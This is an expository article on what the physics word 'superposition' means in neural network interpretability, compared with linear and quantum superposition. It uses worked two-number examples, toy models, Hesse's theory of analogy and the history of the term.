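# Superposition, interference and holography: what three words from physics mean in neural network interpretability

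## The network terms needed, and a way to check a borrowed word

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks work inside, sometimes write that a language model stores its features in superposition, that the features interfere, and that the storage is holographic. All three words come from physics, where they have older, different meanings. A physicist reading this description for the first time will probably think of a quantum state that is a weighted sum of other states, of waves that strengthen each other in one place and cancel in another, and of a hologram, which is a recording of such a wave pattern. The physicist could then easily conclude that the model holds many possible answers at once and settles on one when somebody looks.

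Interpretability researchers usually use "superposition" to mean that one layer of a network represents more features than it has numbers to put them in. Many features therefore share the same numbers, and reading one picks up some error from the others. Researchers treat this as a separate subject from quantum superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explicitly excluded from their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

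In neural networks, the three words all concern lists of numbers, so a reader who can multiply and add can check many of the claims about them. That requires only the terms below, and two numbers at a time are enough to show how each one works.

### The terms, on lists of two numbers

A neural network works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, does some arithmetic, and passes on a new list. The list that one layer produces for one input is its *activation vector*. The layer's *width*, or dimension, is how many numbers the list has, and is written m. Large language models have widths in the thousands, but suppose a layer has width 2 and produces the activation vector (0.4, 2.2) for some text. Each position in the list is a *neuron*, so on this text one neuron has the value 0.4 and the other 2.2.

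*Weights* are the numbers by which a network multiplies its activations. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay fixed, while the activation vector changes with each input. If the next layer has the weights (0.6, 0.8), it computes 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 0.24 + 1.76 = 2. Multiplying two lists position by position and adding up the results is called taking their *dot product*.

A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the origin on a sheet of paper. The dot product of two arrows of length 1 is 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point opposite ways, and 0 if they are at a right angle, in which case their directions are called *orthogonal*. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) both have length 1 and are orthogonal, because their dot product is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The arrows (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) are not orthogonal, because their dot product is 0.6. At most two directions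 on a sheet of paper can be mutually orthogonal, and in a layer of width m, at most m can be.

A *linear map* takes several dot products of the same vector, one for each row of weights. With the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the activation vector (0.4, 2.2) becomes (2, 1). By definition, applying a linear map to two vectors separately and adding the results gives the same answer as adding the vectors first and then applying the map. For example, the same map sends (1, 0) to (0.6, −0.8) and (0, 1) to (0.8, 0.6), and it sends their sum, (1, 1), to (1.4, −0.2), which is the sum of the two results.

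Networks put a nonlinear function between their linear maps. The simplest common choice is the *ReLU* (short for rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. For example, it changes (1.4, −0.2) into (1.4, 0). The ReLU doesn't have the piece-by-piece property. It changes (1, −1) and (−1, 1) into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1), but the sum of the original vectors is (0, 0), which it leaves unchanged.

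*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "neuron" only for positions that something in the architecture singles out. A ReLU does this because it acts on each position separately. Without such an operation, the positions are arbitrary. The paper's example is the word embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word. One could apply any reversible linear map to all the embeddings and build the reverse map into the weights that follow. The model would behave identically, but the numbers in each position would be quite different.

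A *feature* is a property of the input whose value the network represents. Shi and colleagues give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. This definition is loose, but Elhage and colleagues found it hard to give a satisfactory one. They considered three working definitions and wrote with this one in mind: a feature is a property that would get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. They also warn against settling on a definition too early.

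The *feature direction* is the vector that a feature adds to the activation vector when it is present, scaled by the feature's value. Let French have the direction (0.6, 0.8) and dog the direction (−0.8, 0.6). A text with the French value 2 and the dog value 1 then produces

2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (1.2 − 0.8, 1.6 + 0.6) = (0.4, 2.2),

which is the activation vector from the start. The linear map above, which turned (0.4, 2.2) into (2, 1), recovered the two feature values exactly. An operation that does this job is a *readout*, or decoder. In general notation the activation vector is h = Wf, where f is the list of feature values and W is a table of weights with the feature directions as its columns.

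Neither neuron in this example belongs to a single feature, since French alone changes both numbers, and so does dog. Shi and colleagues make the same point by starting with one feature on each neuron and rotating both directions together by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, although no information is lost. Looking at neurons one by one can therefore mislead a reader about how the features are arranged. It is safer to look at the feature directions and their dot products, because a rotation leaves the dot products unchanged. If the layer must also represent a third feature, some of the directions have to overlap, because two dimensions have room for only two orthogonal directions. Interpretability researchers call this overlap feature superposition when the features can still be recovered.

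All this arithmetic assumes that features add directions to the activation vector, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues say that it "isn't a trivial claim". They support it partly with word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" appears to lead to "queen", as it should if royalty and gender each have a direction. The hypothesis requires only the last step, from a feature's value to the activation vector, to be linear. The value itself can depend on the input in a complicated, nonlinear way, as whether a text is French depends on its letters.

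Finally, a *sparse* feature is one whose value is zero on most inputs. Suppose 5% of texts are French, 5% mention a dog, and the two are independent. Together, these features contribute (0, 0) to the activation vector on about 90% of texts, a vector along just one of the two feature directions on 9.5%, and a mix of both directions on 0.25%, or one text in 400. So sparse features rarely occur together, and much of what follows depends on that.

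### Why researchers build toy models

The feature directions in the example were known because they were invented. Nobody has a list of the feature directions in a trained language model. Shi and colleagues point out that one first needs a hypothesis about how properties of the input relate to the activations, and then has to estimate the directions. If the estimate and the theory disagree, either could be wrong.

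A *toy model*, a very small network trained on invented data whose true features the experimenter knows, avoids this problem. Elhage and colleagues used lists of feature values as inputs, with each value zero with a set probability and otherwise drawn at random between 0 and 1. The network uses a linear map to compress this list into a shorter activation vector. It then takes the dot product of that vector with each feature direction, adds a constant to each result and applies a ReLU. Training adjusts the weights and constants to bring the output close to the original list, and errors on some features count more than errors on others.

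*Toy Models of Superposition* opens with a network that has to pass five features through two numbers. Its weights are five arrows in a plane, one for each feature, and anyone can measure the angles between them. If one arrow is (0.6, 0.8) and only its feature is present, with the value 0.7, the activation vector is (0.42, 0.56). The dot product of that vector with the arrow is 0.252 + 0.448 = 0.7, the feature's original value. We can check a claim about overlap or error in such a network without interpretation, because the correct answer is in the data. When most features were present most of the time, the trained network kept the two most important ones at a right angle and dropped the other three.

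Philosophers of science use "toy model" more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes toy models as extremely simplified and strongly distorted renderings of their targets, which usually predict poorly. Toy models in interpretability have a slight advantage because they are themselves neural networks, so they show what at least one neural network does. How far this carries over to large models is uncertain, and Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

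### Sorting what a borrowed word brings with it

A borrowed word amounts to a compressed analogy. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave a way to unpack analogies by sorting properties into three groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the groups with her standard example, which compares a gas to a crowd of tiny billiard balls. The *positive analogy* contains the properties known to be shared, such as mass. The *negative analogy* contains the properties known to differ, such as colour, which billiard balls have and gas molecules lack. The *neutral analogy* contains the properties not yet known to be shared or to differ, such as having the same cross section, the target area that each molecule or ball presents to the others in a collision.

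The terms are older than Hesse's book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) traces them to the economist John Maynard Keynes in 1921. It also defines the neutral class more strictly, as statements accepted about the familiar system for which nobody yet knows whether a counterpart is true of the other. Membership therefore depends on what is known and should change as people learn more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that every neutral entry should ideally end up as positive or negative. Its example is Bohr's model of the atom, which worked well for hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron.

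The physicist Maxwell made his analogy between gases and elastic spheres conditional on a calculation. He proposed to first derive the laws of motion for a great many small, hard, perfectly elastic spheres, and wrote that "an important physical analogy" would follow if their properties corresponded to those of gases.

Two refinements of Hesse's scheme matter for network terms. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026), which applies her account to machine learning, counts a property as part of the negative analogy if both systems have it but in different forms. A borrowed word can therefore mislead even when what it names has a real counterpart in the network. The other refinement is Hesse's notion of a formal analogy, in which the same equation describes two systems, such as a swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit. Whatever follows from the equation alone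 holds for both systems, and that can be a lot, but facts about the pendulum's string don't carry over to the circuit.

The danger is treating neutral entries as positive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes nineteenth-century physicists who thought of atoms as something like tuning forks, and so searched the light atoms emit for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body. The analogy guided their search for many years, and quantum theory eventually gave an entirely different explanation of the light. It is worse when people keep collecting data that suit the analogy, so that they never see it fail.

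Philosophers disagree about whether an analogy can count as evidence. Hesse argued in 1974 that it can, if the two systems share actual properties and not only an equation. Paul Bartha replied that the analogy is already part of what we know, so noticing it cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis. At most, it makes the hypothesis worth taking seriously. For neural networks, we can mostly leave this question open because we can measure the weights and activations, and on either view a measurement is better evidence than a resemblance.

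### The four steps

A reader who meets a borrowed word in a claim about a network can proceed as follows.

1. Find which meaning the author intends. A definition near the word's first appearance often settles it, and so does the kind of quantity that the author goes on to report.
2. List what that meaning predicts about the network, and use Hesse's sorting to keep apart what people already know to hold, what they know to fail, and what nobody has checked.
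3. Calculate or test the unchecked predictions. In a toy model this may take a few dot products; in a large network it takes an experiment.
4. Restate the claim without the borrowed word. If the new version is weaker than the old one, the word was supplying the difference.

The word "fires", for example, comes from neuroscience, where it means that a nerve cell sends an all-or-nothing pulse. In a network with a ReLU, it normally means only that a neuron's value is above zero. Somebody who writes that the first neuron in the example above fires for French text probably means this.

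The nerve-cell meaning doesn't fit the first neuron, because it implies just two states, and the neuron's value is 0.6 when the French value is 1 and 1.2 when the French value is 2. The network meaning implies a value above zero whenever the text is French, which is also wrong. On a French text that mentions a dog, with both features at 1, the neuron gets 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the ReLU turns this into zero. Without the borrowed word, the claim becomes that the neuron's value is 0.6 times the French value minus 0.8 times the dog value, or zero if the result is negative.

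## Recognising which superposition a text means

The first of the four steps matters more for "superposition" than for most borrowed words, because the word already had two meanings in physics before anyone applied it to neural networks. Linear superposition is ordinary and occurs in everything from water waves to the linear maps inside a language model. Quantum superposition is strange, and it is the meaning most readers have heard of.

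### Linear superposition

A system obeys the superposition principle if its response to a sum of inputs is the sum of its responses to each input alone:

f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b).

When two pebbles drop into a pond, the height of the water where their ripples cross is the sum of the heights each ripple would have produced alone. A crest of 2 mm and a crest of 1 mm make a crest of 3 mm, while a crest of 2 mm and a trough of 1 mm leave a crest of 1 mm. The ripples then travel on unchanged. This only works for small ripples, because tall waves steepen and break, and adding heights no longer predicts the surface.

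An overdriven amplifier breaks the rule in a way that is easier to calculate. Suppose it doubles any voltage but can't put out more than 10 volts. A 3-volt signal comes out as 6 volts, and a 4-volt signal as 8. Together the signals make 7 volts, which should come out as 14 but comes out as 10.

In a network, the linear maps satisfy the superposition principle but the ReLU does not. The activation vector of the French text that mentions a dog was a linear superposition in the physicist's sense, but it was not feature superposition, because the layer had as many dimensions as features. The claim that activation vectors are linear superpositions of feature directions only restates the linear representation hypothesis, which doesn't specify how many features there are or whether any overlap.

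### Quantum superposition

The simplest quantum system is the *qubit*, which gives one of two results, 0 or 1, when measured. Its state is a list of two weights, (c₀, c₁), which can be complex numbers. A complex number has the form x + iy, where i is the square root of −1, and its squared magnitude is x² + y². The probability of getting 0 is the squared magnitude of c₀, and the probability of getting 1 is the squared magnitude of c₁, so the two must add up to 1. For example, the state (0.6, 0.8i) gives 0 with probability 0.36 and 1 with probability 0.64. The state (1, 0) always gives 0, and (0, 1) always gives 1. Every state with two nonzero weights is a superposition of these two states.

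The *relative phase* of a qubit's weights, which for real numbers is just whether their signs agree, can change the result of a measurement. This distinguishes a qubit from a coin under a cup, which is already heads or tails, so that any weights only describe our ignorance. The states (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which physicists call plus and minus, both give 0 or 1 with equal probability. But another measurement has plus and minus as its two possible results. The probability of each result is the squared magnitude of the dot product of the state with the vector for that result. (With complex weights, one first flips the sign of i in one of the vectors.) The plus state's dot product with plus is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so it always gives plus, while the minus state's is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, so it never does.

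Unlike a qubit in the plus state, a qubit in either (1, 0) or (0, 1), with us not knowing which, would give plus only half the time. Its dot product with plus is 0.707 in either case, and the square of that is 0.5. The plus state is therefore not just an unmeasured 0 or 1.

Measurement also changes the state. If measuring a qubit in the plus state gives 0, its state becomes (1, 0), and repeating the measurement gives 0 again. The plus-or-minus measurement would have given plus with certainty before, but now it gives each result half the time.

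Whether a state counts as a superposition depends on the *basis*, the set of orthogonal states chosen to describe it. Plus is a superposition in the basis of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not in the basis of plus and minus, where it has only one part. The state (1, 0) is an equal superposition in the plus-and-minus basis, because adding plus and minus and dividing by √2 gives (1, 0).

Ordinary language has no good word for the way the parts combine. In *Is Superposition Really an “OR”?*, the physicist Strassler (2025) tries "and" and "or" on a hydrogen atom and a nitrogen atom that share two boxes. The atoms are in a superposition of "both in the left box" and "both in the right box". If "and" were right, one could confirm both parts, but anyone who looks finds both atoms on the left or both on the right. "And" is also needed within each part, since "both in the left box" means that the hydrogen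 is on the left and the nitrogen is on the left. Using it for both purposes leads to nonsense. Schrödinger's cat dies if a certain atom decays, so the superposition combines "atom intact and cat alive" with "atom decayed and cat dead". If "and" joined these, it would follow that the cat is alive and the atom has decayed, which no experiment will find.

"Or" correctly describes what people find when they look, but it normally implies that the atoms were in one particular box all along. Strassler objects that if we bring the boxes together before measuring the atoms, we see quantum interference, which requires at least two paths to the final state. Atoms that had definitely been in one box would have had only one path. Neither "or" nor "and" can express the difference between a plus and a minus sign. Strassler still uses "or" for teaching, which he calls a pragmatic choice. He notes that people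 who favour the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possibility happens in some branch of the universe, may prefer "and".

### One vector, read three ways

The vector (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.707, 0.707), can be a qubit, an activation vector or a sum of waves.

A qubit with equal weights on 0 and 1 is in the plus state. If somebody measures a thousand such qubits, about five hundred will give 0 and the rest 1, in an unpredictable order. Measurement leaves each qubit in the state (1, 0) or (0, 1) and erases the original weights, so nobody can read both weights off a single qubit.

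If the same vector, (0.707, 0.707), is an activation in a layer where French has the direction (1, 0) and dog has the direction (0, 1), its dot product with each direction is 0.707. Calculating these products doesn't change the vector, and repeating the calculation gives the same results. The text is in French and mentions a dog, so "and" is accurate here, although it wasn't for the atoms.

In the wave case, two musical tones might each reach a microphone with an amplitude of 0.707. The air pressure there is the sum of the two, and a filter tuned to either tone will measure 0.707. The squared amplitudes have a meaning here too, because each tone carries half of the power, but both halves arrive and the measurement isn't random.

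Scaling the vector separates the cases further. Multiplying it by 10 gives (7.07, 7.07), which is the same sound played louder and means larger feature values in the network, but isn't a possible state of a qubit. Multiplying the original vector by −1 changes nothing measurable about a qubit, but in the network it gives (−0.707, −0.707), which a ReLU would turn into (0, 0).

This becomes feature superposition only when the layer has a third feature, such as "is a recipe", which might have the direction (0.707, 0.707). The same activation vector could then come from a French text about a dog or from a recipe that is neither French nor about dogs. If the three features rarely occur together, a readout designed for one feature at a time will usually be right. Interpretability researchers call this arrangement superposition even when a text has only one of the features, so that no feature directions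 are added together. Physicists apply the word to a particular state, such as that of a wave or a qubit, whereas feature superposition is a property of the weights and concerns all the features that the layer can represent across all inputs.

| | Linear superposition | Quantum superposition | Feature superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is added | Signals in a linear system, such as the heights of ripples | States of one quantum system | Feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value |
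| Which numbers are allowed | Any, positive or negative | Complex weights whose squared magnitudes add up to 1 | Real feature values, which are zero on most inputs |
| Must the parts be orthogonal? | No | Yes, if they are the possible results of one measurement | No, and some of them must overlap |
| What reading does | Gives the same result each time and need not disturb the signal | Gives one of the possible results at random and changes the state | Gives the same result each time, with some error from other features, and leaves the vector unchanged |
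| What limits the number of parts | Nothing, as long as the system stays linear | The number of results that one measurement can tell apart, which is 2 for one qubit and 2ⁿ for n qubits | The width, the sparsity of the features, the kind of readout and the error one accepts |

All three columns describe weighted sums, so the analogy between them is formal in Hesse's sense. It doesn't extend to randomness or change on measurement, because neither follows from addition.

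### How the word got into neural network research

The current web version of *Toy Models of Superposition* names a 2016 paper on word meanings as the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that Elhage and colleagues knew of. But the field was using the word long before 2016.

Connectionists, who model thinking with networks of simple units, used "superposition" to mean vector addition. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) wrote that connectionist models had "traditionally" represented the conjunction of two propositions by "pattern superposition, i.e. vector addition". If one pattern of activity stands for "it is raining" and another for "it is cold", their sum stands for both. Smolensky adopted the method and worked out when it fails. The network must be able to tell a + b from c + d. It always can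 if the patterns are linearly independent, meaning that no pattern is a weighted sum of the others, but n such patterns need at least n units.

One of Smolensky's examples shows how easily different pairs of strings can have the same sum. Take the strings ax, bx, ay and by, and represent each as the sum of a vector for its first letter in first position and a vector for its second letter in second position. Adding the vectors for ax and by gives a₁ + x₂ + b₁ + y₂. Adding the vectors for bx and ay gives the same sum, whatever vectors are chosen for the letters.

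The requirement of one unit per pattern is almost the opposite of feature superposition. Smolensky did also consider overfull networks, and claimed that his representation would "saturate gracefully" as the structures grew. He used "interference" for what happens between structures in an associative memory, which stores patterns and retrieves them using other patterns as cues. He also draws an analogy with quantum physics in his introduction, but it concerns how discrete symbols can exist in a continuous vector space. So an author can mention quantum physics and still use "superposition" to mean only addition.

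The philosopher Tim van Gelder's thesis, *Distributed Representation*, defines distributed representation as "semantic superposition", which means that many contents share the same space. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, he was confident in 1991 that this covered virtually all the standard examples from the brain, connectionism, psychology and optics. The weights can also be shared. *Distributed vs. local representation* describes it as standard for one set of connection weights to represent many input-output associations. A claim about shared weights is different from one about activations and needs a different test.

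Meanwhile, other researchers were building memories by adding vectors. Kanerva (2025), in *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's*, dates neural-net associative memories for long vectors to the 1970s. In his view, suitable operations for computing with such vectors arrived only in 1991, with Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, which Plate published at greater length in 1995. Systems of this family are now often called vector symbolic architectures. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, describe how these systems use addition. The designer gives each symbol a random vector of perhaps 10,000 numbers and represents a set of symbols by adding their vectors. To check whether a symbol is in the set, one compares its vector with the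 sum. This would work perfectly if the vectors were orthogonal, but long random vectors are only nearly orthogonal, and the remaining overlaps produce what Frady and colleagues call cross-talk noise.

Feature superposition is very close to superposition in a vector symbolic architecture. The main difference is that the designer of a vector symbolic architecture chose the vectors and has a list of them, whereas a language model's feature directions come from training and nobody has a list of them.

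The 2016 paper that Elhage and colleagues credit is about word embeddings. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what an embedding contains when a word has several senses. "Tie", for example, can mean an article of clothing or a drawn match. Imagine that somebody labelled every occurrence of the word by its sense and trained a separate embedding for each. The paper's claim is that the ordinary embedding is roughly a weighted sum of these,

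v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃) + …,

with no negative weights. Under the paper's mathematical model of text, the weights for a word with two senses are the relative frequencies of the senses. If a word occurs 300 times in one sense and 100 times in the other, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

These weights resemble quantum probabilities only superficially. The weights themselves add up to 1, whereas in a qubit the squared magnitudes of the weights do. More importantly, the embedding is the same list of numbers wherever the word occurs, and looking it up never returns one sense at random. Arora and colleagues tested their claim by picking random pairs of words, merging each pair into one invented word and training embeddings for the invented words. They then used cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1, to compare these embeddings with the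 predicted sums. With a standard embedding method called GloVe, the average similarity was 0.91 for a thousand pairs and 0.77 for thirty thousand, so the sum is a good approximation but not exact.

Up to this point the paper is about linear superposition, but its next step is much closer to what interpretability researchers now mean by superposition. There are infinitely many ways to write the vector for "tie" as a sum, so Arora and colleagues looked for a set of directions that many words could share. They found about 2,000, which they called atoms of discourse, and approximated each word by a sum of a few. Word embeddings usually have only a few hundred dimensions, so there are more atoms than dimensions, and each word uses only a few atoms. This is essentially feature superposition, though the paper doesn't use that name.

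The other route into interpretability began with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. According to Elhage and colleagues, researchers came to suspect that the combined activity of other neurons determines which feature is present. This became the "superposition hypothesis", which Olah and colleagues put forward in 2020 in work on the circuits of image-recognition networks. In the September 2022 version of *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues named only this origin and a separate one in work on storing several models in one set of weights, and they credited Arora later.

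Whether Arora deserves the credit depends on which meaning of superposition is intended. If it means adding patterns together in a network, Smolensky was already calling it traditional 26 years before Arora. If it means a learned representation with more feature directions than dimensions, Arora is a much better candidate, although designed memories had already relied on overlapping vectors. Elhage and colleagues claimed only that they knew of nothing earlier. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) said he was not claiming any novelty and asked readers for earlier references.

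Olah's note also shows how far the meanings have diverged. It discusses several ways for neurons to represent coloured shapes, such as four shapes in four colours. One way uses eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape, so that a red triangle activates the red neuron and the triangle neuron. By Smolensky's definition this is a superposition, because the pattern for "red and triangle" is the sum of the patterns for "red" and "triangle". Olah calls it composition and contrasts it with superposition. His example of maximal superposition uses only four neurons, whose on-off patterns give sixteen codes, one for each coloured shape. That scheme can represent only one object at a time, so it never adds the patterns for two objects. A connectionist text from 1990 can therefore correctly call the eight-neuron scheme a superposition, while an interpretability text from 2023 can correctly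 say it isn't one.

### Other technical meanings

In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues name several other meanings of "superposition" that they exclude. A search for "superposition" and "neural network" will turn up all of them.

- Kolmogorov's superposition theorem is about putting functions inside other functions. It guarantees that one can build any continuous function of several variables, on a bounded range, from addition and continuous functions of one variable. For example, xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2 needs only addition, squaring and multiplication by constants. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks take their name from this theorem.
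- Superposition coding is a method in communications. A transmitter adds the signals for several receivers, usually at different strengths. A receiver with good reception can decode the strongest signal, subtract it and then decode a weaker one.
- Superposition of parameters, models or task vectors means combining several trained models in one set of weights. Elhage and colleagues call a version of this "model level" superposition, and trace it to work by Cheung and colleagues on how to stop a network from losing old skills when it learns new ones.

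### Questions that identify the meaning

If the author gives no definition, a few questions usually settle the matter.

1. What does the author combine? It may be signals, states of a quantum system, feature directions, functions or whole models.
2. Does the author compare a number of features with a number of neurons or dimensions? If so, the text is almost certainly about feature superposition. If the author only takes one vector apart into a sum, it is linear superposition.
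3. What happens when somebody reads the same thing twice? Random results and a changed state belong to quantum superposition. A fixed result with some error belongs to feature superposition or to a memory built from sums.
4. Where did the vectors come from? If a designer drew them at random, the text is probably about a vector symbolic architecture, and if training produced them, it is probably about interpretability.

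The phrase "computing in superposition" sometimes describes a quantum computer, but *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Emerging Hardware* (2021) uses it for the feature that sets vector symbolic architectures apart from conventional computing. These systems combine ordinary lists of numbers, and reading a list doesn't change it. Frady and colleagues explain that the advantage is being able to apply an operation once to a sum of symbols instead of once to each symbol. This uses the property f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b).

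Elhage and colleagues use almost the same phrase for something the equation can't explain. They trained a small network to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Computing them exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) would take two neurons per feature, or 200 in total. When the features were sparse enough, the network approximated the absolute values by sharing neurons among several features. Absolute value doesn't obey the superposition principle, since |3 + (−3)| is 0 while |3| + |−3| is 6. The network's method depends on the features rarely being present together, while the vector symbolic method can handle many symbols in the same sum until the cross-talk gets too large.

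## Checking whether a network's features are in superposition

Descriptions of feature superposition often mention only addition. For example, *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) explains it as concepts being "linearly overlaid" within a network's representations. The French text that mentions a dog fits this description, although its layer had no feature superposition.

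Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, gave a stricter definition, which Shi and colleagues adopted for their survey. A set of features is in superposition if

1. every feature direction in the set has a nonzero dot product with at least one other direction in the set, and
2. a single readout recovers every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance.

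The tolerance applies to a score called R², which is 1 minus the readout's mean squared error divided by the feature's variance. The variance is the mean squared distance of the feature's value from its average. R² is 1 if the readout is exactly right every time, and 0 if it does only as well as always guessing the average. With a tolerance of 0.1, every feature needs an R² of at least 0.9.

The French and dog features fail the first condition because their directions are orthogonal. The second condition rules out directions that overlap so much that information is lost. If both features had the direction (1, 0), the activation vector (1, 0) could come from a French text or from a text about a dog, and no readout could distinguish the two.

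Neither condition requires more features than dimensions. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) have a dot product of 0.6, but a linear readout recovers both features exactly. Dividing the second number of the activation vector by 0.8 gives the first feature, and subtracting 0.75 times the second number from the first number gives the second feature. The definition therefore counts these two features in two dimensions as being in superposition. Shi and colleagues add a separate measure, the *packing degree*, which is the largest number of features that meet both conditions, divided by the width. It is 1 in this example. Interpretability researchers usually use "superposition" to mean a packing degree above 1, which orthogonal directions cannot reach.

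### Why polysemantic neurons are not enough

A network can have polysemantic neurons without having features in superposition, as the 45-degree rotation from the first section shows. The rotation turns the directions (1, 0) for French and (0, 1) for dog into (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707). The first neuron then has the value 0.707 × (French − dog), and the second has the value 0.707 × (French + dog). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features are not in superposition because their directions are still perpendicular.

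Both neurons are polysemantic, but the dot product of the two directions is still 0, so the first condition fails. A network might even use the rotated arrangement to multiply two features x and y by computing ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, which requires one neuron for the sum and one for the difference.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on small networks with at least as many dimensions as features. In these networks, the random starting weights can put several features on the same neuron, and a training penalty that favours sparse activity can keep them there, even though other neurons are free.

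It is also easy to see meaning in a neuron's responses. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the texts that most strongly activated random directions and found coherent patterns about as often as they did for trained neurons. Superposition can also occur without neurons in the strict sense, since a word embedding can represent more features than it has dimensions.

### The 2022 toy model in symbols

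Both conditions are easy to check in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The network compresses a list x of n feature values into m numbers, h = Wx, and then approximates the list as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so Wᵀh contains the dot product of h with every feature direction. A negative constant in b can cancel small errors from other features. For a feature that the network doesn't represent, the constant can supply the feature's average value.

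Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss,

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and the sums run over all inputs and features.

Suppose W has three columns at 120 degrees to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). Toy models sometimes learn this arrangement in training. Let the constants be zero. If only the first feature is present, with the value 0.8, then h = (0.8, 0) and the dot products are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. The ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so the output is (0.8, 0, 0), which is exactly right. If the first two features both have the value 0.8, the output is (0.4, 0.4, 0), so the right features are active but their values are halved. If all three features have the value 0.8, their contributions to h cancel, so h is (0, 0) and the output is the same as for an input with no features present.

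Elhage and colleagues compared their ReLU model with a linear model that was identical except that it had no ReLU. In one experiment, both models passed 20 features through 5 numbers, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. The linear model kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the features were. The ReLU model did the same when the features were always present. As they became sparser, it represented more than five by letting their directions overlap. The less important features began to overlap first, initially in *antipodal pairs*, whose two directions are exact opposites, and later in other arrangements. The results for 80 features and 20 numbers were similar.

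Elhage and colleagues checked for superposition with two measurements of the weights. The length of a feature's column shows whether the network represents the feature at all. To find out whether the feature shares its dimension with others, they scaled its column to length 1, took the dot product with every other column, and added up the squares. A total of 0 means the feature has a dimension to itself. A total of 1 or more means some group of other features can produce as strong a reading as the feature itself.

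The linear model can't gain from overlap because its outputs depend linearly on only m numbers. If n features are independent and have equal variance, the squared errors of any linear readout add up to at least n − m times the variance of one feature. For the triangle, which has three features in two dimensions, the total error is therefore at least the variance of one feature. Spreading this error over all three features is no better than keeping two of them exactly and predicting the mean for the third.

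This may surprise a physicist, because the superposition principle holds only in linear systems. The activation vector in the toy model is a linear sum, but the network represents extra features only when it has a nonlinear readout. Confusingly, Prieto and colleagues use "linear superposition" in a different sense. They say a feature is in linear superposition if it belongs to a set that meets both conditions and a linear readout can recover it to within the tolerance, and in non-linear superposition if only a nonlinear readout can do so.

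### Two features in one number

Antipodal pairs are simple enough to calculate completely, and Shi and colleagues use one as their worked example. The numbers from the first section fit it well: 5% of texts are French, 5% mention a dog, and the two are independent. Each feature has the value 1 when present. The layer has width 1, with direction 1 for French and −1 for dog, so h = French − dog. The readout takes ReLU(h) as the French value and ReLU(−h) as the dog value.

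| Text | Probability | h | Readout (French, dog) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| French only | 0.0475 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Dog only | 0.0475 | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The mean total error from sharing is 0.0025 × 2 = 0.005. The alternative is to use the single number only for French and always report that there is no dog. That is wrong on the 5% of texts that mention a dog, so its error is 0.05, ten times as large. For a general probability p, the error is 2p² with sharing and p without it, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half.

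Each feature has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and a mean squared error of 0.0025, so its R² is 1 − 0.0025/0.0475, or about 0.947. With a tolerance of 0.1, the two features are in superposition and the packing degree is 2. With a tolerance of 0.05, they are not in superposition, because 0.947 is just below the required 0.95. Whether features count as being in superposition can therefore depend on the chosen tolerance, even when everything about the network is known.

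A linear readout does much worse. Its best estimate of French is 0.05 + h/2, which gives 0.55 for a French text, 0.05 for a text with neither feature and −0.45 for a text about a dog. Its R² is exactly 0.5, and making the features rarer doesn't help. The errors on the two features add up to 0.0475, the same as if the layer stored French alone and the readout always guessed 0.05 for dog, so the shared arrangement gains nothing with a linear readout. A poor score from a linear readout therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing from a layer.

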